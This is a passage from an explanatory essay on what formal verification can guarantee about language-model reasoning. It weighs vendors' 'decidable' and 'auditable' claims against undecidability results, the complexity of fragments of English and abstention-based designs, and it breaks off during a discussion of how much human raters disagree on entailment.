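# Can a language model's reasoning be made decidable or auditable? What formal verification of natural-language reasoning guarantees

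## What is claimed, and what "decidable" and "auditable" mean

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that something meets a precisely written specification. Engineers and mathematicians have applied it to chips, computer programs and theorems for decades. More recently, researchers and companies have applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text how to continue a text plausibly. A model asked whether an expense is tax-deductible will reply in fluent English, but nothing about how it composes the reply guarantees that the reply is correct. The proposed remedy is to restate the reply in a formal language, meaning a notation with fixed grammar and meanings, and have a second program prove or reject it.

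People who build such systems promise answers that are "decidable", "auditable" or "provably" right. These words have exact meanings in logic and looser ones in law and business, so it matters which meaning the builders intend.

### What the makers claim

Pramaana Labs (2026), a Palo Alto start-up that announced $27 million of seed funding in June, makes the most definite promise. The company writes the rules of a field, such as the US tax code or a clinical protocol, in a formal language. When a customer asks a question, the system translates it into a formal statement and passes it to a proof engine, which returns either a proof that a machine can check or the rule that the answer breaks. The company says the system gives no answer until it has a proof, and that it has "never produced a confidently wrong verified answer". An ordinary language model still handles the questions, according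 to SiliconANGLE's *Pramaana Labs raises $27M to make AI prove its answers* (2026). The checking layer on top of it uses Lean, an open-source language for writing machine-checkable proofs.

The announcement gives no figures to support the claim, such as how many questions the system has answered or refused, and doesn't identify who judged the answers. We found no published test elsewhere. The company cites as precedents AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that generated Lean proofs for competition mathematics problems, and Catala, a French project that has turned parts of the country's tax and benefit rules into executable code. AlphaProof is evidence that a machine can find proofs, and Catala is evidence that people can encode law, but neither provides much evidence for the step in between, translating a customer's question and circumstances into the formal language. The Next Web's *Pramaana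 Labs raised $27M to wrap AI in mathematical proof* (2026) cautions that someone has to codify the rules first and that "the work is still ahead of the product". Pramaana plans to spend part of the money on training its translation and proof-finding models, which suggests that neither was finished in June.

Midas, a New York company founded by medallists of the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, makes a broader promise. Its president says in Midas' *World's Leading Mathematicians Unveil Platform to Transform AI from Plausible to Provable* that results are "proven before they are allowed through". Beyond finished answers, the company also means to verify models, training data and reasoning processes, according to BetaNews' *Midas wants AI systems to prove that confident-sounding responses are actually right*. But a proof needs a statement to prove, and it is unclear what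 that statement would be for a collection of training data in biotech, one of the company's target fields. The launch release contains no example of a statement Midas has proved, and no test.

The word "decidability" itself comes from Curt Doolittle, in *Doolittle's Position on Ending “Terrible” LLM Code using Runcible*, an undated post in the third person about his system Runcible. It starts from a complaint about computer code. Models, on this view, reach for whatever usually looks like good code and lose track of a carefully designed structure as a project grows. The post sets out four conditions for a cure:

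- a permanent, explicit representation of the design
- generation driven by constraints, with verification as more than an afterthought
- a training or inference objective that rewards long-term integrity
- some grasp of what a change will cause

According to the post, Runcible supplies all four. It runs every consequential language model output through "decidability protocols", as well as tests for truth, reciprocity (the framework's term for ethics) and feasibility, and it stores a "Decidability Record" for each relevant claim.

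The post's description of Runcible is in tension with its earlier argument. Runcible "does not replace the base model" but wraps it and adjudicates its outputs, and the post had ruled out this kind of check after generation as a cure. The post also does not claim that anyone has trained a model on the new objective. It reports no test, and general web searches found no other page by Doolittle that reports one. For now, the claims about all three products therefore rest on their makers' statements.

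### Four steps from premises to an answer

A system of this kind works in four steps: choosing premises, translating them into a formal language, deriving a conclusion, and reporting the conclusion in words. (Amazon sells a checking service that follows the same plan.) The guarantees people associate with proof apply to the derivation. The other three steps need a different kind of support.

The premises are the statements that the system takes as given, such as the text of a policy and the facts of one person's case. They *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all of them are. "Every nurse on this ward has had the training" and "Ana is a nurse on this ward" entail "Ana has had the training". The entailment holds even if the first sentence is false and Ana has not had the training. Researchers who test language models often use a looser notion of entailment, in a task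 called natural-language inference (NLI). The task is to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and researchers usually score the answers against labels that human readers chose.

Translating a natural-language statement into a formal language is *formalisation*, and when a model does the translating it is *autoformalisation*. A formalisation is *faithful* if it means what the original means, so a faithful version of a mistaken contract clause repeats the mistake. The teaching notes *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* separate two tasks that are often both called autoformalisation. In the first, the model turns an informal claim into a precise formal statement. The difficulty is making the statement faithful, and producing it does not prove it. In the second, the model looks for a proof of a fixed formal statement. The search space is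 enormous, but a program can check each candidate with little computation, so the model can guess freely and the program will reject bad guesses. No comparable check catches bad translations in the first task.

Two kinds of program handle derivation. A *solver* decides or searches for entailments in a formal language without human help. A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, checks formal proofs step by step, whether a person or a program wrote them. Kernel's *Fixing Mathematics, one Theorem at a Time* describes how Lean goes through the lines of a proof, without needing a person, to check whether they prove the stated theorem. Lean cannot check whether the stated theorem is the one the author had in mind. A proof assistant contains a small core program, the *kernel*, which accepts or rejects each proof. Every guarantee depends on the kernel being correct, so its developers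 try to keep it small enough for people to inspect. A proof that the kernel accepts can serve as a *certificate*, an object that comes with an answer and that a separate program can check.

A system is *sound* if everything it certifies is correct by the stated standard. It is *complete* if it can certify everything that is correct by that standard. Soundness alone does not make a system useful, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. Some papers give soundness as a percentage, which is a rate measured on a set of test questions and not a guarantee.

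Pramaana's sentence about never being confidently wrong reads as a claim of soundness. It doesn't address completeness, since it could be true of a system that declined 99 of every 100 questions. It also doesn't define "wrong", which seems the bigger gap. If "wrong" means wrong by the rules as Pramaana encoded them, a working proof checker makes the claim true almost automatically. Supporting the claim for the tax code as courts and officials apply it requires comparing the verified answers with the judgement of competent people, and the company has reported no such comparison.

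### One policy, two proofs

An example shows how much those two standards can differ. Under a company's policy, staff may take parental leave if and only if they have worked there for a year. Sam worked there for 8 months as a temp and then 6 months as a permanent employee. May Sam take parental leave?

Write L(x) for "x may take parental leave", t(x) for the number of months that x has worked as a temp, and p(x) for the number of months that x has worked as a permanent employee. Take "a year" to mean 12 months, and let x range over the staff. If all months count, the policy becomes

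∀x ( L(x) ↔ t(x) + p(x) ≥ 12 )

or in words: for every member of staff x, x may take leave exactly when the two numbers add up to at least 12. If only permanent months count, it becomes

∀x ( L(x) ↔ p(x) ≥ 12 )

Here is the derivation with all months counted.

1. ∀x ( L(x) ↔ t(x) + p(x) ≥ 12 ) (premise: the policy)
2. t(Sam) = 8 (premise: a fact)
3. p(Sam) = 6 (premise: a fact)
4. L(Sam) ↔ t(Sam) + p(Sam) ≥ 12 (from line 1, putting Sam for x)
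5. t(Sam) + p(Sam) = 14 (from lines 2 and 3, by arithmetic)
6. t(Sam) + p(Sam) ≥ 12 (from line 5, since 14 ≥ 12)
7. L(Sam) (from lines 4 and 6)

So yes, Sam may take leave. And here is the derivation with only permanent months counted.

1. ∀x ( L(x) ↔ p(x) ≥ 12 ) (premise: the policy)
2. p(Sam) = 6 (premise: a fact)
3. L(Sam) ↔ p(Sam) ≥ 12 (from line 1, putting Sam for x)
4. ¬( p(Sam) ≥ 12 ) (from line 2, since 6 is less than 12; "¬" means "not")
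5. ¬L(Sam) (from lines 3 and 4)

So no, Sam may not.

Neither derivation contains a mistake, and a kernel would accept both. The disagreement is over what "worked here" covers, which rerunning the checker or using a better one can't resolve. A lawyer would consult the definitions in the staff handbook, employment law, and what the company did the last time a former temp asked. Loading both formulas into the system as a precaution would also be a bad idea, because the premises would then entail both L(Sam) and ¬L(Sam). In standard logic a contradiction entails every statement, so the system could produce a valid proof of any answer to any question.

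Suppose the policy had said "if" instead of "if and only if". The permanent-months formula would then be ∀x ( p(x) ≥ 12 → L(x) ), under which anyone with at least 12 permanent months gets leave and nothing follows about anyone else. Together with Sam's 6 months, it would entail neither L(Sam) nor ¬L(Sam). The proper response is *abstention*, a third output that a system gives when it has no certificate for yes or no. A person in a hurry, or a model, could easily read the "if" as "if and only if" and tell Sam no.

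Errors can also enter at the start and end of the process. At the start, the premises may be badly chosen. The numbers 8 and 6 may come from a payroll database that lists agency temps under a different employer, and the policy text may be last year's. At the end, a model that has to put L(Sam) into friendly English might write that Sam can start paid leave on Monday, even though nothing in the proof concerns pay or dates.

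### "Auditable"

Suppose the company's system told Sam yes, and stored the policy text, the all-months formula, the two numbers, the seven-line derivation and the wording of the reply. Together these form an *audit record*, the stored inputs, rules, certificate and answer that let an outsider check a decision later. Here "auditable" means that somebody else can recheck the answer. An auditor can rerun the derivation, and can also read the formula and object that the handbook excludes temps.

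*Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) calls for tax advice to come with a trace of logical steps, so that taxpayers and auditors can verify how each answer was derived. In its design, a language model translates statutes and a taxpayer's details into logic programs, which a symbolic solver runs. Midas seems to mean something similar when it says that people can audit proof but not fluency.

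"Auditable" can also mean that the record shows why the model gave the answer it did. Sam's record doesn't show this, because the derivation begins after the model chose to include the temp months. The model may have included them because most of the leave policies in its training text do, or Sam's hopeful phrasing may have influenced it. The choice may also have been chance, in which case a second run could have produced the other formula. Similarly, the tax system's trace fully accounts for what the solver did with the program it received, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that program.

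Whether this matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. Sam's manager wants to know whether this one decision holds up, and a visible formula that can be challenged may be enough for that. An inspector who wants to know whether the next temp will be treated the same way needs to know something about how the model usually behaves, and stored records may or may not help with that. Doolittle does not list what Runcible's Decidability Record contains, so it is hard to tell which kind of evidence he is offering.

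### "Decidable"

In logic, a class of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one algorithm halts with the right answer on every question in it. "Does person x qualify under the all-months formula, given t(x) and p(x)?" is a decidable class, since a program only has to add two numbers and compare the sum with 12. Some classes are not decidable, even though the questions in them are precise. A class is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm halts on every question whose answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is a program that generates every possible proof, shortest first, and stops when it reaches a proof of a given statement. If no proof exists, the program runs forever, and someone watching it can't tell whether it will still find one.

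People also call a system decidable when it always returns a verdict. This is far easier to achieve than what logicians mean by the word, which also requires every verdict to be right. A program that prints "yes" to every question always returns a verdict, and so does a language model told to reply with one word.

In a lawyer's sense, a matter is decidable if the rules leave no room for discretion. A court has very little discretion in applying a speed limit of 50, but a great deal in applying a duty to drive with reasonable care. A matter can be decidable in this sense but not in the logician's, and vice versa. Whether a given computer program will ever stop involves no discretion, yet no algorithm can answer that question for all programs. The leave policy left someone a real choice about temps, yet an algorithm can easily handle either formula. Encoding the policy only moved that discretion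 to whoever picked the formula, who may have done so months before Sam asked and without noticing there was a choice.

Both SiliconANGLE and The Next Web quoted Pramaana's chief executive, Ranjan Rajagopalan, as saying that once there is a codified version of the tax code, "the reasoning on top of it starts becoming deterministic". A deterministic procedure does the same thing every time it gets the same input, but it may be wrong every time, and it may never halt. The remark also applies only after codification, by which point contestable readings of the tax code are already in the formulas.

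Doolittle's "decidability protocols" are harder to classify because his post does not define the term. They do not seem to guarantee a verdict, since outputs that fall short may come back with explicit limits and open conditions attached. They would be decision procedures in the logician's sense only if someone had defined truth, reciprocity and the rest formally enough for a program to apply the definitions, and the post contains no such definitions. The lawyer's sense probably fits best, as an aspiration to have tests strict enough that no one has to use judgement. An outsider would need to see the tests to say whether they come close.

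A result by the philosopher Michael Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, connects the senses exactly. He proposes that AI systems in high-stakes fields assert or deny a claim only when they can produce a certificate that the public can inspect and contest. Otherwise they must return "Undetermined". A certificate can be a formal proof, but it can also be something else, such as a bundle of cited records. An assertion under this rule means only that the claim has adequate support by a declared standard, not that it is true.

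A decision procedure for a class of questions always halts with the right answer to any question in the class. A system meets this definition if it answers yes or no to every question in its declared scope, never "Undetermined", and its certificates are always sound, since a sound certificate guarantees that the answer is right by the declared standard. Anyone who promises both a verdict and a sound certificate every time is therefore promising, knowingly or not, that the questions in scope form a decidable class. If they don't, one of the two promises has to be dropped. Jülich concludes that the system has to return "Undetermined" wherever no certificate is available, so it isn't a caution setting that a developer can adjust.

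Pramaana Labs describes two outcomes, a proof or a broken rule. For income tax with every relevant number supplied, those two may well cover every case, since the task is mostly arithmetic and comparison. But a failed search for a proof does not show that any rule is broken. The prover may have run out of time, or the rules may not settle the question, as with Sam under the policy with a plain "if". The company's statement that the system refuses to answer before it proves allows for a third outcome, but the announcement is missing figures, including how often customers would get that outcome.

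A developer can always get decidability by declaring a small enough scope, such as questions about two numbers and a threshold. But customers ask their questions in English and want answers to the questions they asked. Logicians approach this problem through *fragments of English*, sets of sentence forms that each have a fixed meaning, such as "every A is a B" and "some A is not a B". Whether some sentences in a fragment entail another is a mathematical question, and so is whether any algorithm can always answer such questions.

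## What theorems say about deciding entailment

Whether entailment in English is decidable isn't yet a precise question, because nobody has written down a fixed meaning for every English sentence. The question is precise for first-order logic, the formal language used in the leave-policy formulas, apart from their arithmetic. First-order logic has predicates such as L(x), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if", and the quantifiers ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is at least one"). In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that entailment in this language is undecidable. As Pratt-Hartmann explains in *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language* (2015), this means that no computer program can determine, for every first-order argument, whether its premises entail its conclusion.

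### Why no program can decide every argument

Turing's proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H always answered this question correctly. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop on its own text, and does the opposite, looping forever if H answers "stops" and stopping if H answers "runs forever". When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H answers about it. H is therefore wrong about D, so no correct H can exist.

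No program can decide every first-order entailment, because first-order sentences can describe a computer running a program. For any program and input, we can write premises that give the machine's starting state and how each step follows from the one before, with the conclusion "at some moment the machine has stopped". If the program stops after 40 steps, a proof can follow those steps in order, so the premises entail the conclusion. If it never stops, its endless run is a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the premises don't entail it. A program that decided every first-order entailment would therefore also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

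First-order entailment is still semi-decidable. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that whenever first-order premises entail a conclusion, a finite proof of it exists. (This is his completeness theorem. His more famous incompleteness theorems are about arithmetic.) Coppola's *A Categorization of Complexity Classes for Information Retrieval and Synthesis* (2024), a self-published preprint, notes that verifying a proof is trivial and that the hard part is deciding whether one exists. So the program that generates every possible proof eventually confirms any conclusion that follows from the premises, but it runs forever on any that doesn't.

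The theorem also limits which answers can come with a checkable certificate. When a conclusion follows from the premises, the proof is the certificate. But no format of checkable certificate can cover every case where the conclusion doesn't follow. If one did, a program could search for a proof and for such a certificate in parallel, and it would always stop with the right answer, which the theorem rules out.

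### Everyone has someone taller

Write T(x, y) for "x is taller than y" and B(x) for "x is bald", and take these premises:

1. ∃x (x = x) (someone exists)
2. ∀x ∃y T(y, x) (everyone has someone taller)
3. ∀x ∀y ∀z ( T(x, y) ∧ T(y, z) → T(x, z) ) ("taller" is transitive)
4. ∀x ¬T(x, x) (nobody is taller than themselves)

Do they entail ∃x B(x), "someone is bald"? Obviously not, since they don't mention baldness. But consider how a program might find that out.

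It could search for a proof. The premises don't entail the conclusion, so no proof exists, and the search never ends.

The program could also search for a counterexample, a situation in which the premises are true and nobody is bald, by trying every possible arrangement of one person, then of two, then of three. This search fails too, because the premises are true only in situations with infinitely many people, and the program tries only finite ones. By premise 1 there is somebody, say a₁. By premise 2 there is an a₂ taller than a₁, an a₃ taller than a₂, and so on. By premise 3 each person in the sequence is taller than everyone before them. If anyone appeared twice, they would be taller than themselves, which premise 4 rules out, so the sequence contains infinitely many people.

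A counterexample does exist. Suppose the people are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, "taller" means "greater", and nobody is bald. A programmer could handle this argument by adding a routine that tries the number line, so the example shows only how two particular methods fail. But Church and Turing proved that whatever routines the programmer adds, the program will run forever or give a wrong answer on some arguments.

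Real organisations are finite, but this makes entailment decidable in principle only if the headcount is fixed. With exactly 300 people, a program could go through all the arrangements of "taller", though there are 2 to the power of 90,000 of them. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that restricting attention to finite situations without fixing their size does not make entailment decidable. A rulebook can also easily contain a rule like premise 2, such as "Every member of staff has a more senior member of staff who approves their expenses". No finite company can satisfy this rule, because somebody is at the top. The rule therefore contradicts the staff list, which has the same effect as loading both readings of the leave policy.

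### How much English a program can decide

The theorem concerns all of first-order logic, but a customer's questions may need only a small part of it. Logicians have measured how hard the problem is for various fragments of English. They usually ask whether a set of sentences is *satisfiable*, meaning that some possible situation makes all of them true. Pratt-Hartmann and Third, in *More Fragments of Language*, call the difficulty of this question the semantic complexity of a fragment. Deciding satisfiability also decides entailment, because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises plus the negation of the conclusion are unsatisfiable.

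Take the simplest fragment, the sentence forms of Aristotle's syllogisms: "every p is a q", "some p is a q", "no p is a q" and "some p is not a q". Suppose the premises are "every nurse is a member" and "no member is a contractor", and the conclusion to test is "no nurse is a contractor". Add its negation, "some nurse is a contractor", and draw arrows for the sentences with "every" and "no":

nurse → member → not contractor

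The added sentence requires a person who is both a nurse and a contractor. The arrows from "nurse" lead to "not contractor", so no such person can exist. The set is therefore unsatisfiable, and the conclusion follows. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) describes this method, which works for every set of syllogistic sentences. Each "every p is a q" also gives an arrow from "not q" to "not p". The diagram has only two points for each noun, so a program can follow every path and stop.

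Deciding entailment gets harder as the grammar gets richer. Computer scientists classify decidable problems by how much time or memory they need as the input grows. The classes used here, from easiest to hardest, are NLOGSPACE (very little memory), PTIME (time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length), NP (a proposed solution can be checked in PTIME), EXPTIME (exponential time) and NEXPTIME (a proposed solution can be checked in exponential time). A "complete" problem is as hard as any other in its class.

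| What sentences may contain | Example | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogistic forms only | No carpenter is a dentist | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Syllogistic forms and transitive verbs | Some artist admires no beekeeper | NLOGSPACE-complete |
| Syllogistic forms and "who is" | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter | PTIME-complete |
| Syllogistic forms, "who is" and "who is not" | Every artist who is not a beekeeper is a carpenter | NP-complete |
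| Transitive verbs and relative clauses together | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | EXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with restricted pronouns | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with unrestricted pronouns | Every officer who outranks an officer outranks every officer whom he outranks | Undecidable |

Schlegel and colleagues give the complexity classes for transitive verbs and relative clauses separately. Pratt-Hartmann and Third established the class for the two together, according to *On the Complexity of the Numerically Definite Syllogistic and Related Fragments*. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) give the class for restricted pronouns in *Natural Language Satisfiability*.

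How complicated sentences look is a poor guide to how hard it is to decide entailment between them. Adding transitive verbs to Aristotle's syllogisms leaves the complexity class unchanged, even though the verbs introduce relations between people. Adding "who is not" makes the problem harder, because "every artist who is not a beekeeper is a carpenter" means that every artist is a beekeeper or a carpenter. A program then has to consider cases, and 20 such sentences can produce about a million combinations. Schlegel and colleagues report that allowing terms like "non-artist" alongside transitive verbs moves the problem from NLOGSPACE to EXPTIME. It is proven that no algorithm can solve every instance of an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time. Nearly everybody expects the same of NP-complete problems, but it has not been proven.

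Entailment becomes undecidable once pronouns can refer to any earlier noun. The sentence about officers is trivially true if "he" is the first officer, since anyone outranks the people they outrank. If "he" is the second officer, the sentence says that if x outranks y and y outranks z, then x outranks z, which is transitivity again. A formula for this reading needs three variables, one for each person. The trivial reading needs only two, because the formula can reuse y for a different person once the earlier one is no longer needed.

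The restriction on pronouns keeps every sentence within two variables. Any satisfiable set of two-variable sentences is true in some finite situation, so the search for either a proof or a finite counterexample, which failed in the example of the taller people, always ends here. Sentences with three variables lose that guarantee and can describe the steps of a computer.

Pratt-Hartmann (2017), in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation*, proved that if sentences use only two variables and one word is declared transitive, a program can decide whether a set of them is true in some finite situation. With two such words, the problem is undecidable, whether or not the situations have to be finite. So a vocabulary with both "is part of" and "is an ancestor of" may already make the problem undecidable.

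Complexity classes describe the worst case, and real questions may be much easier. Schlegel and colleagues generated tens of thousands of problems in each of five fragments, one of them EXPTIME-complete, with 15 to 30 sentences per problem for most of the data. The theorem prover they used, Vampire, finished on every one. Madusanka and colleagues point out that randomly generated sets are often easy, because a few sentences are usually easy to satisfy together and a large number almost certainly contain a contradiction. The hard problems lie in a narrow band between. (Both groups used the problems to train language models, which is a separate task from solving them with a prover.) For a company with a modest rulebook, a mistranslated sentence is probably a bigger risk than exponential time. Still, its sales material ought to distinguish a solver that always finishes eventually from one that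 finishes in the time a customer will wait.

### Buying decidability by saying less

Every practical way around the theorem restricts what people can express.

A controlled language is a version of English with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. The best-known example is Attempto Controlled English, which researchers at the University of Zurich have developed since the 1990s. In ordinary English, "the customer inserts a card with a code" could mean that the card carries a code or that the customer uses a code to insert it. Attempto's rules always attach "with a code" to the verb, so a writer who means that the card carries the code has to write "a card that carries a code". This gives each sentence one fixed meaning, though people may still disagree with the meaning a rule assigns.

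Entailment can still be undecidable in a language whose sentences have a fixed meaning. The full language has relative clauses and pronouns and translates into a variant of first-order logic, so the Church-Turing theorem applies to it. Writers can keep entailment decidable by using only a smaller part of the language, such as the part that translates into decidable versions of OWL, a family of languages for defining categories and the relations between them.

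Datalog, a language for rules over databases, restricts the rules instead. A rule has conditions and a conclusion, as in "if x is taller than y and y is taller than z, then x is taller than z". Coppola quotes the standard safety requirement from a textbook by Serge Abiteboul and colleagues: every variable in the conclusion must also appear in a positive (un-negated) condition. A safe rule can therefore only produce facts about things already in the database. With 100 people there are at most 10,000 facts of the form "x is taller than y", so a program can apply the rules until they produce nothing new, then stop.

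The transitivity rule is safe, even though it has three variables. "Everyone has someone taller" is unsafe because the y in its conclusion, T(y, x), appears in no condition. The rule is supposed to produce a new person. Datalog therefore excludes the premise that started the endless sequence. It also excludes conclusions with "or", so it can't express "every artist is a beekeeper or a carpenter". If a fact can't be derived, that shows only that the rules don't entail it. Many database systems also treat it as false, which is a further choice made by whoever set them up.

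Arithmetic needs its own restriction. The leave policy with ∀ removed, so that it is about one employee at a time, belongs to quantifier-free linear arithmetic. Formulas in this language can add whole numbers, compare them and combine the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", but they can't multiply two unknowns. A solver can always decide whether some numbers make such a formula true. This makes it possible to compare the two readings of the policy before anyone applies for leave. Ask the solver for months t and p, neither of them negative, such that

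t + p ≥ 12 and p < 12

and it may return Sam's 8 and 6, or some other pair for which the readings disagree.

Entailment is undecidable in general if formulas can multiply unknown whole numbers, as Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 by completing earlier work by three other mathematicians. Rulebooks often require multiplication, such as hours times rate or income times a percentage. The numbers are known when a program applies the rules to one customer, but not when it checks whether two rules conflict for some possible customer. Checking a rulebook for conflicts can therefore be undecidable even when applying it is decidable, and a developer who offers both services might be able to promise decidability only for applying the rules.

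### A verdict and a certificate every time

Jülich's design lemma links these results to the way a system answers its users. His systems return one of three statuses, Asserted, Denied or Undetermined. He illustrates them with an imaginary chatbot that people ask whether a minister was corrupt. It scores the public evidence from 0 to 1 and may assert corruption at 0.7 or above. Initially it can establish only that the score lies between 0.42 and 0.81, so it returns Undetermined. After a congressional inquiry reports, the score lies between 0.76 and 0.84, and the status becomes Asserted. Had the inquiry cleared the minister and put the score between 0.12 and 0.29, the status would have been Denied. ("Denied" here shows that the evidence falls short of 0.7. That isn't a proof of honesty.)

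Now suppose that a developer wants to do without Undetermined. Let Σ be the declared scope, the set of inputs the system accepts, and let p(x) be the yes-or-no question it answers about each input x. Assume the following:

- On every x in Σ, the system halts and returns Asserted or Denied, with a certificate.
- A checking program halts on every certificate and accepts the ones the system returns.
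- If the checker accepts a certificate for Asserted, p(x) is true. If it accepts one for Denied, p(x) is false.

Then p is decidable on Σ. Given any x in Σ, we run the system on x, run the checker on the certificate, and print "yes" for Asserted or "no" for Denied. This procedure halts because the system and the checker both halt, and its answer is correct because the checker accepts only certificates that guarantee the answer.

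Jülich's formal statement of the lemma requires a sound certificate only when the answer is Asserted. This is not quite enough, because a system that answered Denied to every question would meet the condition, even for the halting problem, without deciding anything. The lemma holds if Denied also requires a certificate, as it does in his output rules a few pages earlier.

If p is undecidable on Σ, a system with sound certificates must therefore abstain or run forever on infinitely many inputs. If there were only finitely many such inputs, a programmer could in principle add a table of the right answers for them, and the system would then decide p on Σ.

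Abstention can also be necessary inside a decidable scope. Some program will always find the answer for a set of sentences with restricted pronouns, but perhaps not within the 30 seconds that a customer will wait. Jülich makes the time and computing budget part of the declared terms and requires a reason with every Undetermined: too little evidence, a question or source outside the declared scope, bounds too loose to force an answer, or no certificate found within the budget. The reason is useful because a faster computer may help when time runs out but won't supply a clause missing from a policy. He also warns that a vendor can manipulate its abstention rate by changing the scope or the budget, so a low rate means little unless outsiders can see that both stayed the same.

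### Two arguments that prove too little

Developers cap the length of a language model's output at, say, 8,000 tokens (pieces of words), so the model always halts. The cap makes the question of what the model will output on a given input decidable, since it can be answered by running the model. The customer asked a different question, whether the rules entail that she may deduct the expense, and the cap has no bearing on whether the model answers that correctly. No capped model can be right about every first-order argument, because it would then be a program that decides first-order entailment, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

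A better version of this defence is that a model can read only a limited amount of text, so it has finitely many possible inputs. Any finite set of questions is decidable, because some finite table lists the right answers. But with 100,000 different tokens and room for a million of them, the table would need about 10^5,000,000 entries, and nobody has it. The existence of a correct table also gives no reason to think that the model's answers match it.

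Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, comes from the same theory. It concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as "gives the correct tax on every return". By the theorem, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. This rules out a universal verifier, but not a proof about one particular program, and engineers regularly produce such proofs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that no model can ever be reliable, although some pessimists cite it for that claim. It also applies to programs that can accept unlimited input and run without limit. If a model has caps on both, one could in principle test every input, though this would be hopeless in practice.

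*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses a diagonal argument. It lists models h₀, h₁, h₂, … and inputs s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then defines a "ground truth" f so that, for every i, f(sᵢ) differs from the answer hᵢ gives to sᵢ. Every model in the list is therefore wrong about at least one input, and the paper concludes that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible".

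The proof defines f using the models' answers, so f isn't the truth about taxes, leave or anything else. Suppose that h₇ correctly compares a number of months with 12 and that s₇ is the question "is 14 at least 12?" The model answers yes, so f(s₇) has to be no, and the proof counts the model's correct answer as a hallucination. The proof also makes f computable, so some program that isn't on the list gets f right on every input.

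A second theorem in the paper strengthens this to infinitely many errors per model. At input k, the printed proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once. A list that keeps returning to every model (0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on) would repair the proof, but f would still be built specifically to contradict these models.

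The paper's theorem about the halting problem is correct, and whether a program halts doesn't depend on the models. Any computable model that answers yes or no to every question of the form "does this program stop on this input?" must be wrong infinitely often. The proof uses the same finite-table trick as above. The theorem doesn't establish the error rate, which could be one question in two or one in a trillion. It also assumes that the model never abstains. Mohsin and colleagues correctly treat a refusal as a sign of incompleteness, but an incomplete system need not assert anything false. Although first-order entailment is undecidable, a system can be sound for all of it by confirming an entailment only when it has a checked proof and otherwise returning Undetermined.

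These arguments count against a company that advertises a correct yes or no to any question on any subject. They have almost no bearing on a system that compares months of service with 12, or even one that handles a whole leave policy. Judging such a system's reliability requires testing it or proving something about it.

### What training can change

A trained language model is a program, so the Church-Turing theorem applies to it as it does to every other program. More data, a different training objective, a larger model or a second model checking the first can't make an undecidable class of questions decidable. A decidable class is decidable without any training, just as "Does x have at least 12 permanent months?" was decidable before computers existed.

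Training can greatly affect which questions get answered in a reasonable time. A prover that tries every proof in order of length may take longer than the age of the universe to reach one that a trained model guesses in a minute. Training therefore reduces abstentions on questions where a proof exists, and the kernel still rejects bad guesses. A developer could also train the translating model to keep its formulas inside a decidable fragment and to decline questions that don't fit. The fragment would then guarantee that the solver finishes, but only if an ordinary program checked that each formula belonged to it. A developer who claims to have made a model "decidable" by training should therefore be able to produce the fragment's grammar.

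## How far people agree on what a sentence implies

A decision procedure needs a question with one fixed meaning. In a fragment of English, the meaning of every sentence is fixed by stipulation. Sentences in contracts, benefit rules and customers' emails have no stipulated meaning, though they might still have a settled one. Researchers can partly measure how settled it is by showing many people the same two sentences and counting how many think the second follows from the first.

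### Four ways a meaning can be unsettled

"John and Anna are married" is *ambiguous* because it can mean that they are married to each other or that each of them has a spouse. Both readings are exact, and a logician could easily write a formula for either, but someone has to choose one. Listing the readings can also be hard. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier count in which 5% of the sentences in one collection had at least 650,000 possible analyses, with each way of ordering words like "every" and "some" counted separately. Presumably almost none of these would occur to a reader.

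"The flat is near the station" is *vague*. It is true at 200 metres and false at 20 kilometres, but it doesn't stop being true at any exact distance. A formula such as d ≤ 800, where d is the distance in metres, changes the sentence's meaning by adding an exact cutoff.

"The office is closed tomorrow" is *context-dependent*. The wording is clear, but a reader can't tell what it claims without knowing which office it refers to and when it was written. A model given only the text has to leave those details unspecified or guess them.

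"Some of the invoices are overdue" suggests that others are not, but doesn't entail it. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an *implicature*. They distinguish it from an entailment by whether a speaker can cancel it without contradicting themselves, as in "some of the invoices are overdue, in fact all of them are". A formula that captures only the literal meaning leaves out the implicature, even if the reader acted on it.

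### What large panels of readers decide

The looser notion of entailment in NLI research comes from a 2006 definition, under which a premise entails a conclusion if a typical person reading the premise would infer that the conclusion is most likely true. Researchers usually collect a few judgements per pair of sentences, keep the most common one and treat the rest as noise.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement between raters is noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI collections and had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

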